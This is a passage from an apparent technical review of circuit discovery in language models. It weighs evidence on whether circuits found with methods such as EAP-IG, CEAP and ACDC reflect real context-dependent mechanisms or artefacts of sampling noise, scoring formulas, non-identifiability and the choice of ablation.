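The second row is the fairer comparison because Méloux and colleagues did not paraphrase the agreement prompts. On average, paraphrasing changed the circuits no more than generating new prompts did. This supports the sceptics, since a researcher who found one circuit for each wording might attribute the differences between them to the wording. Comparing circuits from two samples of the same wording would show how much difference to expect from sampling alone.

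The bootstrap figures are harder to interpret. In theory, bootstrap datasets vary about as much as new datasets of the same size, so the first two columns should be similar. The bootstrap circuits for IOI in Llama-3.2-1B also disagreed with the full model on 66% of prompts, compared with 15% for the circuits from new datasets, so the two sets of runs probably differed in more than how their datasets were drawn.

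Changing the analysis settings had even larger effects. On Greater-Than in Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, one circuit had 28 edges and another had 10, with only three in common, for an index of 0.086. The searches differed in how they combined scores (sum or median) and in which activations they used as replacements (mean or counterfactual). Both circuits disagreed with the full model on about 20% of prompts. On IOI, two other settings produced circuits that shared only one edge (an index of 0.071), but these disagreed with the model on 69% of prompts, so neither describes it well.

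Some of this disagreement may come from context dependence. If an edge has a large effect on a third of the prompts and none on the rest, the sum of its effects is large but the median is zero. The two rules can therefore select different circuits even with unlimited data.

The instability also has limits. When Méloux and colleagues varied all the settings at once for Greater-Than in GPT-2 small, they obtained 330 circuits, but only 464 of the model's 32,491 edges appeared in any of them, and seven appeared in more than 80% of the circuits. The searches evidently exclude most edges consistently and differ mainly in which of a few hundred candidates they include. A strict cut-off exaggerates these differences, because the last edge included and the first edge excluded may have almost the same score.

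Méloux and colleagues tentatively suggest an average index of 0.8 over at least 100 bootstrap datasets as the minimum for calling a circuit stable. Of the eight combinations of model and task with bootstrap figures, only subject–verb agreement in GPT-2 small meets this minimum.

### A more stable score, and templates that still differ

Some of the instability comes from the scoring formula, and Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026), in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, propose a better one. EAP-IG moves the input in K equal steps from the corrupted prompt to the clean one. It then multiplies the total change in an activation a by its average gradient g. Their method, CEAP, instead multiplies the gradient at each step by the change in the activation during that step:

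$$\text{EAP-IG} = (a^K - a^0)\,\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=0}^{K-1} g^k, \qquad \text{CEAP} = \sum_{k=0}^{K-1} g^k\,(a^{k+1} - a^k)$$

For example, suppose an activation changes by 1/3, 1 and 1/3 over three steps, with gradients of 1, 0 and 1. The output changes by 2/3, which is also the CEAP score. EAP-IG multiplies the total change of 5/3 by the average gradient of 2/3, giving a score of 1.11. A second activation changes by 1 at each step with a constant gradient of 1/3, so both methods score it 1. EAP-IG therefore ranks the first activation higher, although patching the second would change the output more. Wu and colleagues prove that CEAP ranks activations correctly whenever the output is a sum of separate branches, as in this example.

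They compared the methods on the same three tasks in four models, the largest with 2.8 billion parameters. For each task they drew four sets of 1,000 prompts from about 10,000 and compared the resulting circuits. CEAP's circuits overlapped more across prompt sets than EAP-IG's or about as much, depending on the model, task and circuit size, but they were not consistently more faithful. A better formula can therefore remove some of the noise, though the mixed results suggest that it does not remove all of it.

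Even with CEAP, circuits depended on the template. Wu and colleagues computed a separate circuit for each of 1,000 subject–verb agreement prompts in GPT-2 small. The templates fell into two groups, and circuits overlapped substantially within each group but hardly at all between groups. Sampling noise would not produce this pattern, because it would also make circuits for the same template differ. Circuits also varied with the template on the IOI and Greater-Than tasks, and in Pythia-160M.

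The agreement templates differ in structure as well as style. In some, the noun that determines the verb is the last word of the prompt, as in "The teachers the parent". In others it comes earlier, so the model has to retain whether the noun is singular or plural across several words. This difference might explain the two groups, in which case the relevant context would be the noun's position. It might also explain why Méloux and colleagues found stable circuits under paraphrasing, if their paraphrases didn't change such structure.

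*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* raises a related objection to the clusters of IOI circuits that Franco and colleagues found. Changing the order of the names changes the structure of the task, and one can't rule out phantom specialisation without testing whether the circuits are interchangeable.

Wu and colleagues are more sceptical about faithfulness scores on single prompts, which can vary enormously. For one agreement prompt, a circuit of 31 edges missed the full model's behaviour by 27%, while a larger circuit missed it by about 8,000%. Such large percentages arise mostly because the error is divided by the full model's behaviour, which can be close to zero. If the full model's behaviour measures 0.01 and the circuit's measures 0.21, the error is 2,000%. The same absolute error is only 50% if they measure 0.4 and 0.2. The prompts with the worst percentages were generally those on which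 the full model showed little of the behaviour, and their absolute errors tended to be smaller. The extreme recoveries that Miller and colleagues reported for single prompts are therefore weak evidence that a circuit works in some contexts and fails in others.

### Why heads recur and neurons do not

Li and Subramani examined how consistent circuits are from one example to the next, using five models and six tasks, including addition, IOI and science questions. They defined each example's circuit as the 10% of units with the highest scores. For each task, they used 1,000 examples and formed a consensus circuit from the units that appeared in at least half of the examples' circuits. Reuse is the average share of an example's circuit that the consensus circuit covers.

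| | Heads and feedforward layers | Neurons |
|---|---|---|
| Median reuse, EAP-IG | 88.6% | 3.9% |
| Median reuse, RelP | 78.4% | 4.5% |
| Extra damage to own task, EAP-IG | 0.7 points | 29.4 points |
| Extra damage to own task, RelP | 5.4 points | 26.8 points |
| Overlap between EAP-IG and RelP circuits (Jaccard) | 0.23 | 0.16 |

RelP is another gradient-based scoring method. The "extra damage" rows compare the accuracy lost by ablating a task's own circuit with the average accuracy lost by ablating the other five tasks' circuits.

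The high reuse of heads and layers is weaker evidence than it appears. The smallest model, Gemma 2 2B, has 234 such components, 26 of them feedforward layers, and each example's circuit contains 23. Under EAP-IG, feedforward layers make up more than 93% of the consensus circuits in both Gemma models. If every example's circuit were a random choice of 23 of the 26 feedforward layers, each layer would appear in 88% of examples and reuse would be 100%. The small differences in damage also suggest that these circuits mostly contain components that every task needs.

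Low reuse of neurons could mean that the model really uses different neurons for different examples. Reuse was higher on true-or-false logic and on multiple-choice questions about colours, where the content varies little. This fits the idea that neurons respond to particular content, though the tasks also differ in other ways.

Noise could also explain apparent differences between examples. The EAP-IG and RelP scores for heads and layers in the same example had an average rank correlation of only 0.36. The two methods' circuits for one task also overlapped less than EAP-IG's circuits for two different tasks, which had a Jaccard index of 0.56. If changing the method alters a circuit this much, attributing differences between examples to the model is risky. But the methods also measure somewhat different things. Li and Subramani's version of RelP takes gradients on the corrupted prompt, whereas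 EAP-IG averages them over points between the corrupted and clean prompts. As the comparison of noising and denoising showed, a component can matter in one setting and not in the other.

Neurons may also be too small a unit. Suppose 1,000 neurons contribute equally to a function on average, with small random differences between examples, and each circuit keeps the top 100. Each neuron will appear in about 10% of the circuits, so none will reach the 50% threshold and reuse will be zero, even though all 1,000 neurons play the same role throughout. Models probably do spread functions over many neurons, but when Li and Subramani used learned features instead of neurons in Gemma 2 2B, the circuits were only slightly more consistent.

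Noise alone cannot explain the results for neurons. The models have roughly 230,000 to 350,000 neurons each, so 3.9% of an example's circuit is about 900 to 1,400 neurons. If each example's circuit were a random 10% of the neurons, practically none would appear in half of 1,000 examples. On held-out examples, ablating a task's recurring neurons also damaged that task much more than other tasks, though IOI was an exception. Context, noise and the size of the unit probably all contribute to the low reuse. Scoring each example several times with different counterfactual prompts, then checking whether the remaining differences depend on the examples' content, could separate these factors.

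### Several circuits for one task

More data and better scores would not help if several circuits explain the behaviour equally well. *The Dead Salmons* calls this non-identifiability and distinguishes it from estimation error. The strongest evidence for non-identifiability comes from *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (Chen, Jin and colleagues, 2026), which searched for different circuits for the same task. The method trains an on–off switch for every edge, rewarding circuits that are accurate and small. After finding one circuit, it searches again with a penalty for reusing that circuit's edges. Each circuit must perform the task with the contributions of all other edges set to zero.

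Two circuits for indirect object identification (IOI) in GPT-2 had 1,158 and 1,289 edges. Both scored the correct name above the other name on every prompt, but they shared only 96 edges, or 4.1% of their union. Of the 7,382 edges that appeared in at least one of 20 such circuits, only 11 appeared in all 20. For each of several other tasks, the two circuits found also had little in common.

Two researchers who found these circuits in different contexts might well conclude that the model switches between mechanisms. Chen and colleagues also show that standard methods easily produce such differences. One established method removes edges one at a time, and it produced a different circuit when they changed only the order in which it visited the heads within each layer. Edge attribution patching selected different edges when they changed only the names in the prompts.

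However, the shared edges matter more than their number suggests. The two circuits share 96 edges, about twice the 46 expected for random circuits of these sizes. Twenty random circuits would almost certainly have no edge in common, but these twenty shared 11, which achieved more than 90% accuracy alone. When Chen and colleagues removed the first circuit from the model, accuracy fell to 46%, although 1,193 of the second circuit's 1,289 edges were still in place. The second circuit therefore does not simply take over from the first, either because the 96 shared edges were essential or because the rest of the model interfered.

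Preferring one name to another is also a weak test, which many circuits can pass without resembling the full model. Using another search method, Chen and colleagues compared circuits trained only to choose the right name with circuits trained to match the model's whole output distribution. The stricter objective made the circuits more alike, raising the lowest overlap between any two from 6.4% to 34%.

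An even smaller circuit chooses the correct name 86.7% of the time with only three edges, which lead from the input through the first feedforward layer and head 10.7 to the output. But head 10.7 is the negative name mover, which works against the correct answer in the intact model. With its usual attention inputs set to zero, the head may attend to all the words about equally and suppress a name each time it appears. The repeated name would then be suppressed twice, leaving the other name with the higher score. If so, the circuit performs the task by a shortcut that the full model does not use.

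When Chen and colleagues removed these three edges from the IOI circuits they had already found, average accuracy fell to 52.3%, little better than guessing. They then searched for new circuits without the edges and found none with an accuracy above 80%. But when they searched separately on ABBA and BABA prompts, still excluding the edges, they found small circuits that worked well. The three edges therefore seem essential only when the two orders are pooled. This could be real context dependence, but separating the orders also makes the task easier. In ABBA prompts the answer is always the first name, so a circuit can succeed without detecting which name occurs twice.

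### A difference between contexts that improves prediction

The sceptical arguments are weakest when researchers change one part of the prompt and hold the rest fixed. Mohapatra and Bassett (2026), in *Task Context Shapes Component Roles in Language Models*, gave models three facts about which of the points A, B and C had arrows between them. They instructed the models to determine either whether there was a path from A through B to C or whether an arrow led directly from A to C. They then slightly shifted an attention head's output and measured the response at later points in the model.

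The same heads influenced later components differently under the two instructions. Mohapatra and Bassett treated the influences under each instruction as a vector and measured the angle between the two vectors. They did the same with the scores for each component's importance to the answer. The angle was larger for the influences than for the importance scores in all four models tested, by 30° in Gemma-2-9B but by less than 1° in Falcon-H1-7B. All four differences remained significant after a Bonferroni correction, in an analysis that resampled whole groups of prompts sharing the same names.

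This is less conclusive than it sounds. An angle cannot be negative, so noise alone would produce some angle between two estimates of the same influences. One site also dominated the importance scores, which limited how much their direction could change. The 30° difference in Gemma is hard to dismiss, but the difference in Falcon is too small to mean much.

A second experiment offers better evidence. In Gemma-2-9B and Qwen3-14B, Mohapatra and Bassett edited an early activation so that the model read a different fact while the prompt stayed the same. They measured how a later head responded to an earlier one before and after the edit, and used these measurements to predict the later head's response to a separate intervention. Predictions based on the matching condition had 53.6% less squared error in Gemma, and 5.0% less in Qwen, than predictions based on the average of the two conditions.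 If the two conditions had differed only because of noise, the average would have predicted better, because averaging reduces noise.

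## Do different circuits mean different mechanisms?

Most evidence of context dependence is less direct than Mohapatra and Bassett's. Researchers divide prompts by context, search for a circuit in each group and find that the circuits have different edges. Those who favour splitting the data take this as a sign that the model has several mechanisms, meaning different ways of working out the answer. Sceptics doubt that different edges imply different mechanisms.

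The first view relies on the assumption that a model carries out each function through a single mechanism, or nearly so, which Chen and colleagues call the functional anisotropy hypothesis. If that were true, two different circuits would have to reflect two different computations. Their two IOI circuits perform the same task but share few edges, which is evidence against the hypothesis.

### The transfer test

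A transfer test takes a circuit found on one kind of input and evaluates it on another. Rai and colleagues measure the result as a shortfall. If $C_i$ and $C_j$ are the circuits found on prompts of kinds i and j, and $f(C, D_j)$ is a circuit's faithfulness on test prompts of kind j, then

$$\Delta_{i \to j} = f(C_j, D_j) - f(C_i, D_j)$$

Both circuits are run on the same prompts, so the shortfall can't arise merely because one kind of prompt is harder. For example, if $C_j$ scores 0.9 on its own prompts and $C_i$ scores 0.4 on them, the shortfall is 0.5, and $C_i$ lacks something needed for those prompts.

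Overlap between circuits does not reliably predict the result of this test. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, Rai and colleagues' circuits for adding two numbers and for adding three have a Jaccard index of only 0.36, but each performs as well on the other task's prompts as that task's own circuit does. In Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the circuits for two variants of the entity-binding task overlap more, with an index of 0.48, but each performs worse on the other variant's prompts than that variant's own circuit does.

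Transfer tests can also miss differences in mechanism. A circuit with spare edges may contain two mechanisms, as the circuit from mixed arithmetic and entity-binding prompts did, and would then work on both kinds of input. The same edges can also carry different signals, as Franco and colleagues found for a name-mover head. Successful transfer therefore shows that one set of edges is enough for both contexts, but not that the full model uses those edges in the same way in both.

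### Copying rare and common words

*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* applies the test to the copying task described earlier, in which a model has to reproduce the word that followed the first appearance of a repeated sequence. The rule is the same whichever words appear. The paper varies only how common the words are in The Pile, the text used to train the Pythia models.

The study compared four word-frequency bands, each covering about a 3.5-fold range, with 703 words per band and matched word lengths. A fifth, control condition mixed words from all four bands in proportion to their frequency. Each condition had three independently drawn sets of words and prompts, which gave 75 circuits across five Pythia models.

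The search method, ACDC, starts with the whole model and tests one edge at a time. It replaces the edge's activation with the value from a corrupted prompt, and removes the edge if the output stays close enough to the full model's. In the four larger models, every circuit kept at least 80% of the full model's accuracy on its own band. Results from the smallest model are less informative because it copies correctly only 30–67% of the time even when intact.

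The circuits differed by word frequency. In all five models, circuits from the same frequency band overlapped more than circuits from different bands, and the difference was statistically reliable. Circuits for rarer words also tended to be larger in the four larger models. Edges that appeared in all five conditions made up 65.5% of an average circuit in the smallest model but only 15.4% in the largest, which may mean that larger models specialise more.

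### Phantom specialization

The comparison with repeated searches makes this look much less like specialisation. The table gives the average Jaccard index for circuits from the same band and from different bands. It also shows how much accuracy rose when edges from one condition's circuit were added to the strict core, the edges found in all five conditions.

| Pythia model | Overlap, same band | Overlap, different bands | Gain on own condition | Gain on other conditions |
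|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70M | 0.795 | 0.763 | 12.2 points | 9.9 points |
| 160M | 0.589 | 0.557 | 30.4 points | 28.2 points |
| 410M | 0.446 | 0.430 | 45.0 points | 43.4 points |
| 1B | 0.478 | 0.465 | 51.3 points | 48.5 points |
| 1.4B | 0.385 | 0.366 | 75.6 points | 73.3 points |

In the largest model, two searches on the same band disagree about most edges, and changing the band lowers the overlap by only another 0.019. The added edges help other conditions almost as much as their own, whereas the same number of random edges adds only 1–3 points. The paper calls this phantom specialization, meaning that the circuits look specialised but tests find no corresponding difference in what they compute.

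The paper describes the added edges as those found in only one condition, but these gains equal the entire gap between the strict core and the complete circuit. The test therefore seems to have added every edge outside the strict core, including many that other conditions' circuits also contained. If so, it is less surprising that the added edges helped in other conditions.

A second result doesn't have this problem. Circuits reduced to a majority core, the edges found in at least three of the five conditions, recovered at least 99% of the complete circuits' performance in every model above 70M. Edges found in only one or two conditions therefore contributed almost nothing. They were also unstable, since only 1–2% of the edges unique to one condition appeared in all three of its searches. The majority core is much larger than the strict core, which keeps only 14% of the circuit's accuracy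 in the 1.4B model. The majority core also seems to vary slightly by condition, because the sets for different conditions in that model had an overlap of 0.656.

The likely explanation is that many edges are individually dispensable. ACDC can remove any one of them but not all, so small differences between prompts determine which ones remain. To check this, the authors ranked edges with a different method, EAP-IG, and selected the top-ranked edges, as many as the ACDC circuit contained. Between 59% and 84% of the edges unique to one condition were not among those selected, compared with 20–32% of those in the strict core.

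Another experiment tested whether the model's internal representations were interchangeable. It replaced all the activations in the residual stream at the final token with those from a prompt whose words came from another band. In models above 70M, the output switched to the other prompt's target at least 94% of the time. Using a prompt from the same band instead changed this rate by at most 0.4 percentage points.

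This result is weaker evidence for a shared mechanism than it sounds. The swap worked best in late layers, and in three of the five models it worked best in the last layer. By then the model has probably found the target, so the swap would transfer the answer however the model had found it. The result does show that later computation can use the answer in the same form whether the words are rare or common.

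Word frequency still affected when the answer emerged. The model's provisional prediction, read off after each layer, settled after 78–90% of the layers for rare words and 61–72% for common ones. The authors don't know why. The model may need more layers to complete the same computation for rare words, but the difference is real, and finding that the circuits are interchangeable doesn't reveal it.

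### Edge-level and source-level evaluation

The result of a transfer test also depends on which connections the researcher keeps when evaluating a circuit. Suppose a head sends its output to 50 later components, and the circuit includes two of those connections. Edge-level evaluation keeps the two connections and replaces the activations on the other 48. Source-level evaluation keeps all 50, because the head is the source of at least one edge in the circuit.

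In the 1.4B model, the strict core was about 12% accurate at edge level and about 97% accurate at source level, a gap of 85 percentage points. The gap was smallest in the 70M model, at 22 points. A researcher using source-level evaluation would conclude that the strict core was nearly complete, even though most of the performance came from connections the search had not selected for it.

Source-level evaluation is a reasonable way to find which components matter. But it makes successful transfer less informative, because two circuits that share most of their heads can pass even if their selected edges are very different. Transfer between circuits made of whole heads and layers is also weak evidence, because Li and Subramani found that such circuits are hardly specific to a task.

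### A task with two known rules

A test that finds no functional difference is convincing only if it could have detected one. The paper therefore trains ten small transformers on an artificial task with two rules. Each prompt begins with a cue, followed by six random tokens and a query that repeats one of them. Under one cue, the model must find the query's earlier occurrence and copy the token after it. Under the other, it must ignore the six tokens and give the query's partner from a fixed table memorised in training.

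Seven models learned both rules. Before the search for circuits, each model was tested with two separate ablations, one removing all the attention heads in the last three of its four layers and the other removing all the feedforward layers there. In six models, removing attention destroyed copying but spared recall from the memorised table, while removing the feedforward layers badly damaged recall but spared copying. These six models therefore computed the two answers differently.

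The same search and tests then found a clear difference. Circuits for one rule overlapped by 0.789 on average and transferred almost perfectly between repeated searches, while circuits for different rules had an overlap of 0.211. A circuit tested on the other rule chose correctly between the two rules' answers only 58% of the time, little better than guessing.

This rules out the objection that the tests always indicate shared mechanisms. It does not show how well they detect smaller differences, because the two rules relied on different components, one on attention and the other on feedforward layers. The control also suggests that overlap could be a useful first check, since the difference between same-rule and different-rule overlap was 0.58, compared with at most 0.03 for word frequency. Overlap is more informative when researchers compare it with the overlap between repeated searches,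 but they still cannot tell from it whether the mechanisms differ.

### How far the copying result extends

The authors repeated the main analyses on subject–verb agreement, with another 75 circuits. In the three bands they could match for word length, circuits from different bands overlapped about as much as circuits from repeated searches. Circuits were on average 0.2 to 1.9 percentage points more accurate on their own band than on the others, but this advantage was statistically significant only in the 410M model. Circuits for rare words were not consistently larger in this task, so that part of the copying result may be specific to copying.

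The paper acknowledges several limits. The study covered one family of models, two narrow tasks and one property of the input, and matching word lengths doesn't remove every other difference between rare and common words. Its circuits pool token positions, although a separate check found only small differences in how bands used the positions. It treats heads and feedforward layers as whole units, so it can't rule out specialisation among the features inside a component. Depending on the model, the copying test could reliably detect only advantages of at least about 1.3 to 2.6 percentage points. The paper claims that differences between circuits are not enough to establish separate mechanisms, not that all such differences are phantom.

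### Transfer between 136 pairs of task variants

Rai and colleagues found many more failures when they changed the form of the task. They wrote 32 variants of four tasks: IOI, entity binding, arithmetic and sequence completion. The variants differed in complexity (two names or three), syntax (active or passive) or vocabulary (names or labels such as "Person X"). They used EAP-IG to search for a circuit for each variant, with the same numbers of prompts and the same 5% limit as for the mixed tasks.

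They counted a transfer as a failure only if the shortfall exceeded a noise floor. To estimate the floor for each variant, they resampled its test prompts 2,000 times in pairs and recorded the difference between the two faithfulness scores in each pair. The floor is the 95th percentile of these differences, and each comparison used the higher of the two variants' floors. The table combines results from GPT-2 small, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct.

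| Task | Transfers both ways | One way | Neither way |
|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | 3 | 14 | 4 |
| Entity binding | 28 | 70 | 3 |
| Arithmetic | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Sequence completion | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 43 | 86 | 7 |

Entity binding accounts for 101 of the 136 pairs, so the totals mainly describe that task. Many pairs also share a circuit and are therefore not independent evidence.

One of the largest failures came from prompts that list eight objects in eight boxes and ask what one box contains. In Qwen, the first object's circuit scored 0.27 on questions about the eighth object, while the eighth object's circuit scored 0.93 on the same questions. (The paper's main text gives 0.93 as the score of the first object's circuit on questions about the first object, but its full results give 0.80.) The eighth object's circuit scored 1.22 on questions about the first, so this pair counts as a one-way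 transfer.

The seven pairs that fail both ways are the best evidence for different mechanisms. Three involve the last position in entity binding. Another three are the change from names to letter labels in IOI, which failed in every model, so chance is an unlikely explanation. That change may be larger than it looks, because the word "Person" now comes before every label and before the answer, which gives the model another cue.

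The evidence for other failures is weaker. In three of the seven pairs, the smaller shortfall exceeded the noise floor by two percentage points or less. The noise floor also accounts only for the choice of test prompts, not the choice of prompts used in the search, and circuits found from two halves of the same variant's data had an overlap of only 0.58. A new search could therefore produce a circuit that transfers better or worse.

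### What a one-way transfer can mean

The most common outcome is also the most ambiguous. Rai and colleagues suggest that one mechanism may include the other, or that two distinct mechanisms may partly overlap. IOI in Llama fits the first explanation. The circuit for prompts with three people also works on prompts with two, but on prompts with three people, the two-person circuit scores only 0.57, while the three-person circuit scores 0.98. Handling three names may require everything that two names require, plus something more.

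A one-way transfer can also result from a poor circuit. In Qwen, the circuit for entity-binding prompts with three objects scored only 0.41 on its own prompts. The six circuits for other numbers of objects all scored higher on those prompts, so they all transferred to them. The three-object circuit did not transfer to prompts with any other number of objects. One unsuccessful search for a circuit therefore produced six one-way transfers, which provide little evidence about whether the model handles three objects differently.

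The scoring rule also penalises only shortfalls. In the same model, the circuit for eight objects scored 1.98 on prompts with two, so its logit difference was almost twice the full model's after adjusting for the baseline. This counts as a successful transfer even though the circuit does not match the model. If the rule also penalised overshooting, some one-way transfers would become failures in both directions.

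The results also bear on the two IOI name orders that Franco and colleagues separated by clustering. In GPT-2 small, the BABA circuit scored 0.55 on ABBA prompts, close to the ABBA circuit's 0.59. The ABBA circuit scored only 0.52 on BABA prompts, compared with the BABA circuit's 0.85. The BABA circuit can therefore handle both orders about as well as the two separate circuits do. This weakens the case that the orders need separate mechanisms, though it doesn't show that the full model handles them identically.

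### Comparing the two studies

The two sets of results conflict less than their conclusions suggest, partly because the studies summarise transfer differently. In the 1.4B Pythia model, circuits for the two rarer bands averaged 82.9% accuracy on words from those bands, compared with 71.7% for circuits for the two more common bands. The rarer-band circuits showed no such shortfall on the more common words. Under Rai and colleagues' rule, this would probably count as one-way transfer.

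*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* reports this asymmetry but bases its main conclusion on averages over conditions. On average, a circuit in the 1.4B model was 2.3 points more accurate on its own condition than on the others. That average includes circuits for the rarest band of words, which were 11.4 points less accurate on their own condition, and circuits for the most common band, which were 14.4 points more accurate. The paper attributes the asymmetry to circuit size, since the circuits for the rarest words had about 2,570 edges and those for the most common words about 2,020. Circuits for common words may omit edges that make little difference on easy inputs. Rai and colleagues fixed every circuit at 5% of the edges, so differences in size cannot explain their one-way transfers, but a fixed limit may exclude more of the edges that a difficult variant needs.

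The search method alone probably doesn't explain the remaining disagreement. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* repeats its analysis with EAP-IG, the method Rai and colleagues used, and finds that the average advantage on a circuit's own condition is never more than 4.6 percentage points. But in the four larger models, EAP-IG circuits of the same size as ACDC's kept only 2–15% of the full model's accuracy. Ranking edges separately can evidently leave out connections that a working circuit needs, which may explain some of Rai and colleagues' failures.

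The studies also use different measures. The copying study mainly reports how often a circuit gives the correct word, while Rai and colleagues measure how much of the logit difference remains. A circuit can lose much of the logit difference and still rank the correct word first, so measuring the logit difference may reveal changes that don't show up in accuracy.

The remaining difference most plausibly comes from what each study varied. Changing the frequency of the words leaves the copying rule and the layout of the prompt intact, so a model could reasonably use the same mechanism throughout. Asking about the eighth object instead of the first, or replacing names with labels, changes the cues available for finding the answer, and a model could reasonably use different mechanisms. But model size could also contribute, because the copying study used Pythia models of up to 1.4 billion parameters,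 while most of Rai and colleagues' pairs come from models with 7 or 8 billion. Repeating the searches for the seven two-way failures, and ablating groups of components as in the two-rule control, would help separate these explanations.

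## Does the dependence belong to the model or to the ablation?

The result of a transfer test can change if the researcher ablates the rest of the model in a different way. The same is true of most conditional effects, because an ablation compares a component's activation with whatever replaces it. Suppose that in context c the activation is a, its replacement is r, and the later layers simply multiply the activation by w. The effect of the ablation is

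$$e_c = w_c\,(a_c - r_c)$$

The effect can vary between contexts because the later layers use the activation differently (w), because the component produces a different activation (a), or because the replacement differs (r). The first two belong to the model, but the researcher chooses the third.

For example, suppose w is always 1, and the activation is 3 in one context and 1 in another. If the two contexts are equally common, three reasonable replacements give three different pictures:

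| Replacement | Effect in first context | Effect in second context |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 3 | 1 |
| Mean over both contexts (2) | 1 | −1 |
| Mean within each context (3 and 1) | 0 | 0 |

The component seems to help in one context and hurt in the other when it is replaced with the pooled mean, but it seems to do nothing when each context has its own mean. The model is the same in all three rows, so a change of sign between contexts may reflect the choice of replacement more than the component.

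### Zero and mean ablation

*Thinking Sparks!* (2025) points out that zero ablation and mean ablation measure different kinds of importance, because zero ablation removes a head's average output while mean ablation keeps it. A head can therefore matter a great deal under zero ablation and not at all under mean ablation.

Zero ablation and mean ablation gave conflicting results for a feature in layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B that responds when a word or phrase appears for the second time. On 2,000 prompts with a repeated token, setting the output of head 3 to zero reduced the feature's activation by 57%, while replacing the output with its mean raised the activation by 7%. Zero ablation therefore suggests that head 3 drives the feature, and mean ablation suggests that it doesn't. The two methods don't always disagree, since ablating head 6 reduced another feature by about 30% with either one. These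 figures come from one run on one layer, so their exact size matters less than the disagreement.

A head's output is a long list of numbers, and ordinary text almost never makes them all zero. Training therefore doesn't prepare the later layers for a missing output. Suppose a head always adds about 5 to some quantity, and a later component switches on only when that quantity exceeds 4. Zero ablation turns the component off, even though the head's output carries no information about the prompt, while mean ablation leaves the 5 in place and the component stays on.

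But the mean ablation doesn't show that head 3 is irrelevant to the feature either. The mean came from the same prompts, which all contained a repetition. If the head signals repetition in much the same way on each prompt, its mean output includes that signal, as in the last row of the table above. Wang and colleagues avoided this problem in their IOI experiments by averaging over prompts in which no name repeats. Replacing head 3's output with its output on prompts without a repetition would help show whether the feature needs a repetition signal or only a constant offset.

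### Circuits that depend on the replacement

The choice of replacement matters even more for circuits, because testing one means replacing activations throughout the rest of the model. *Circuit Condensation* (2026) found circuits using activations from corrupted prompts, then tested them with other replacements. On a task of completing a function's documentation, circuits in Gemma-3-1B and Llama-3.2-3B scored 0.00 under mean ablation, while one in Llama-3.2-1B still scored 0.92. Results seem to depend more on the replacement when more edges are ablated. A researcher who compares a small circuit from one context with a large one from another could therefore mistake an effect of circuit size for a difference between the contexts.

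*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* tested its own results by changing the replacement values used in ablation. In the copying task, the edges added to the strict core raised accuracy slightly more in the word-frequency condition they came from than in the other conditions. The table shows this advantage, in percentage points, under three kinds of ablation.

| Pythia model | Resample ablation | Zero ablation | Mean ablation |
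|---|---|---|---|
| 70M | 2.3 | 1.2 | 1.6 |
| 160M | 2.2 | 0.0 | 1.5 |
| 410M | 1.6 | −0.1 | 6.8 |
| 1B | 2.8 | 0.0 | 6.9 |
| 1.4B | 2.3 | 0.1 | 4.8 |

The paper concludes that resampling probably produced the advantage, since the advantage nearly disappears under zero ablation. Results from the 160M model support this, because the added edges still raised its accuracy by 12.7 points under zero ablation, whichever condition they came from. The three largest models provide little evidence, because zero ablation left them close to chance and the added edges hardly helped.

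Under mean ablation, the advantage was not statistically significant in any model (p ≥ 0.093), but in the three largest models it was two to four times as big as under resampling. In these models, mean ablation also made the core's accuracy fall to near zero, so the comparison started from there. The advantage may be an artefact, but these results don't rule out a small real one.

### Familiar activations in unfamiliar combinations

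Resample ablation avoids invented values, but it can still put the model in a state that no input produces. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) gives a geometric example. Suppose a pair of activations always lies within 1 unit of its average, (0, 0). The pairs (1, 0) and (0, 1) are both possible. Taking the first number from (1, 0) and the second from (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which is 1.41 units from the average and so never occurs naturally.

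They also constructed a small network in which an intervention creates a conditional effect. The network's natural inputs belong to class A or class B, and one hidden unit is inactive on all of them. The intervention adds the average difference between the classes to a class B activation, and the network then outputs A, as intended. In one of the two cases they examined, this happens only because the added difference activates that hidden unit.

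That unit also contributes to a third class, C. After the same intervention, the network chooses A if a separate context value is below 0.75 and C if it is above 0.75. Without the intervention, the network would not choose C at values just above 0.75. A researcher would correctly observe that the intervention's effect depends on context, but would be wrong to infer that the network normally works this way.

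Grant and colleagues tested three common kinds of intervention on language models and found that all three moved activations away from their natural distribution. The results may still be valid, because the change may not affect later layers. Grant and colleagues recommend reporting how far an intervention moves the activations and testing it in several contexts, though nobody can test every context.

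### The counterfactual prompt

*When Models Decide and When They Bind* (2026) points out that the counterfactual prompt in activation patching largely determines which task the researcher is studying. It uses two counterfactuals for each multiple-choice question. One changes the symbol that labels the correct answer, and the other changes the answer's content. A component that carries only the symbol should matter in the first comparison but not the second, because patching can reveal only what differs between the original prompt and the counterfactual.

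*The Curse of Multiple Mediators* shows how much the choice between noising and denoising affects rankings of attention heads. The table gives the rank correlation between the two sets of scores, which would be 1 if both ranked the heads identically.

| Task and counterfactual | Model | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Subject–verb agreement, one word changed in number | GPT-2 small | 0.996 |
| IOI, names swapped | GPT-2 small | 0.919 |
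| Gender bias | GPT-2 small | 0.603 |
| Greater-Than | GPT-2 small | 0.513 |
| IOI, unrelated names | GPT-2 small | 0.509 |
| IOI, unrelated names | GPT-2 medium | 0.15 |
| Greater-Than | GPT-2 XL | 0.10 |

The two IOI results for GPT-2 small are the fairest to compare because they differ only in the counterfactual. A researcher who used swapped names would conclude that a head's effect hardly depends on the state of the rest of the model, while one who used unrelated names would conclude that it depends heavily on that state.

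With swapped names, noising also misses part of the circuit. All four induction heads fall outside the top 26, including head 5.5, which ranks second when the names are unrelated. This is probably because swapping the names still leaves one of them repeated, so heads that detect the repetition do much the same thing on both prompts and patching them changes little. Unrelated names remove the repetition, so patching these heads has a larger effect.

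### Distance and curvature

Noising and denoising differ by the interaction between a component and its bypass, INT. *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* proves a limit on its size:

$$|\mathrm{INT}| \le \|\delta_M\|\,\|\delta_B\|\,\max\|\nabla^2 \Psi\|$$

As before, δ_M and δ_B are the changes in the component and its bypass between the two prompts, and ‖·‖ is the size of a change. Ψ is the output as a function of the residual stream, and ∇²Ψ is its curvature. The maximum is taken over the region between the four runs that define INT.

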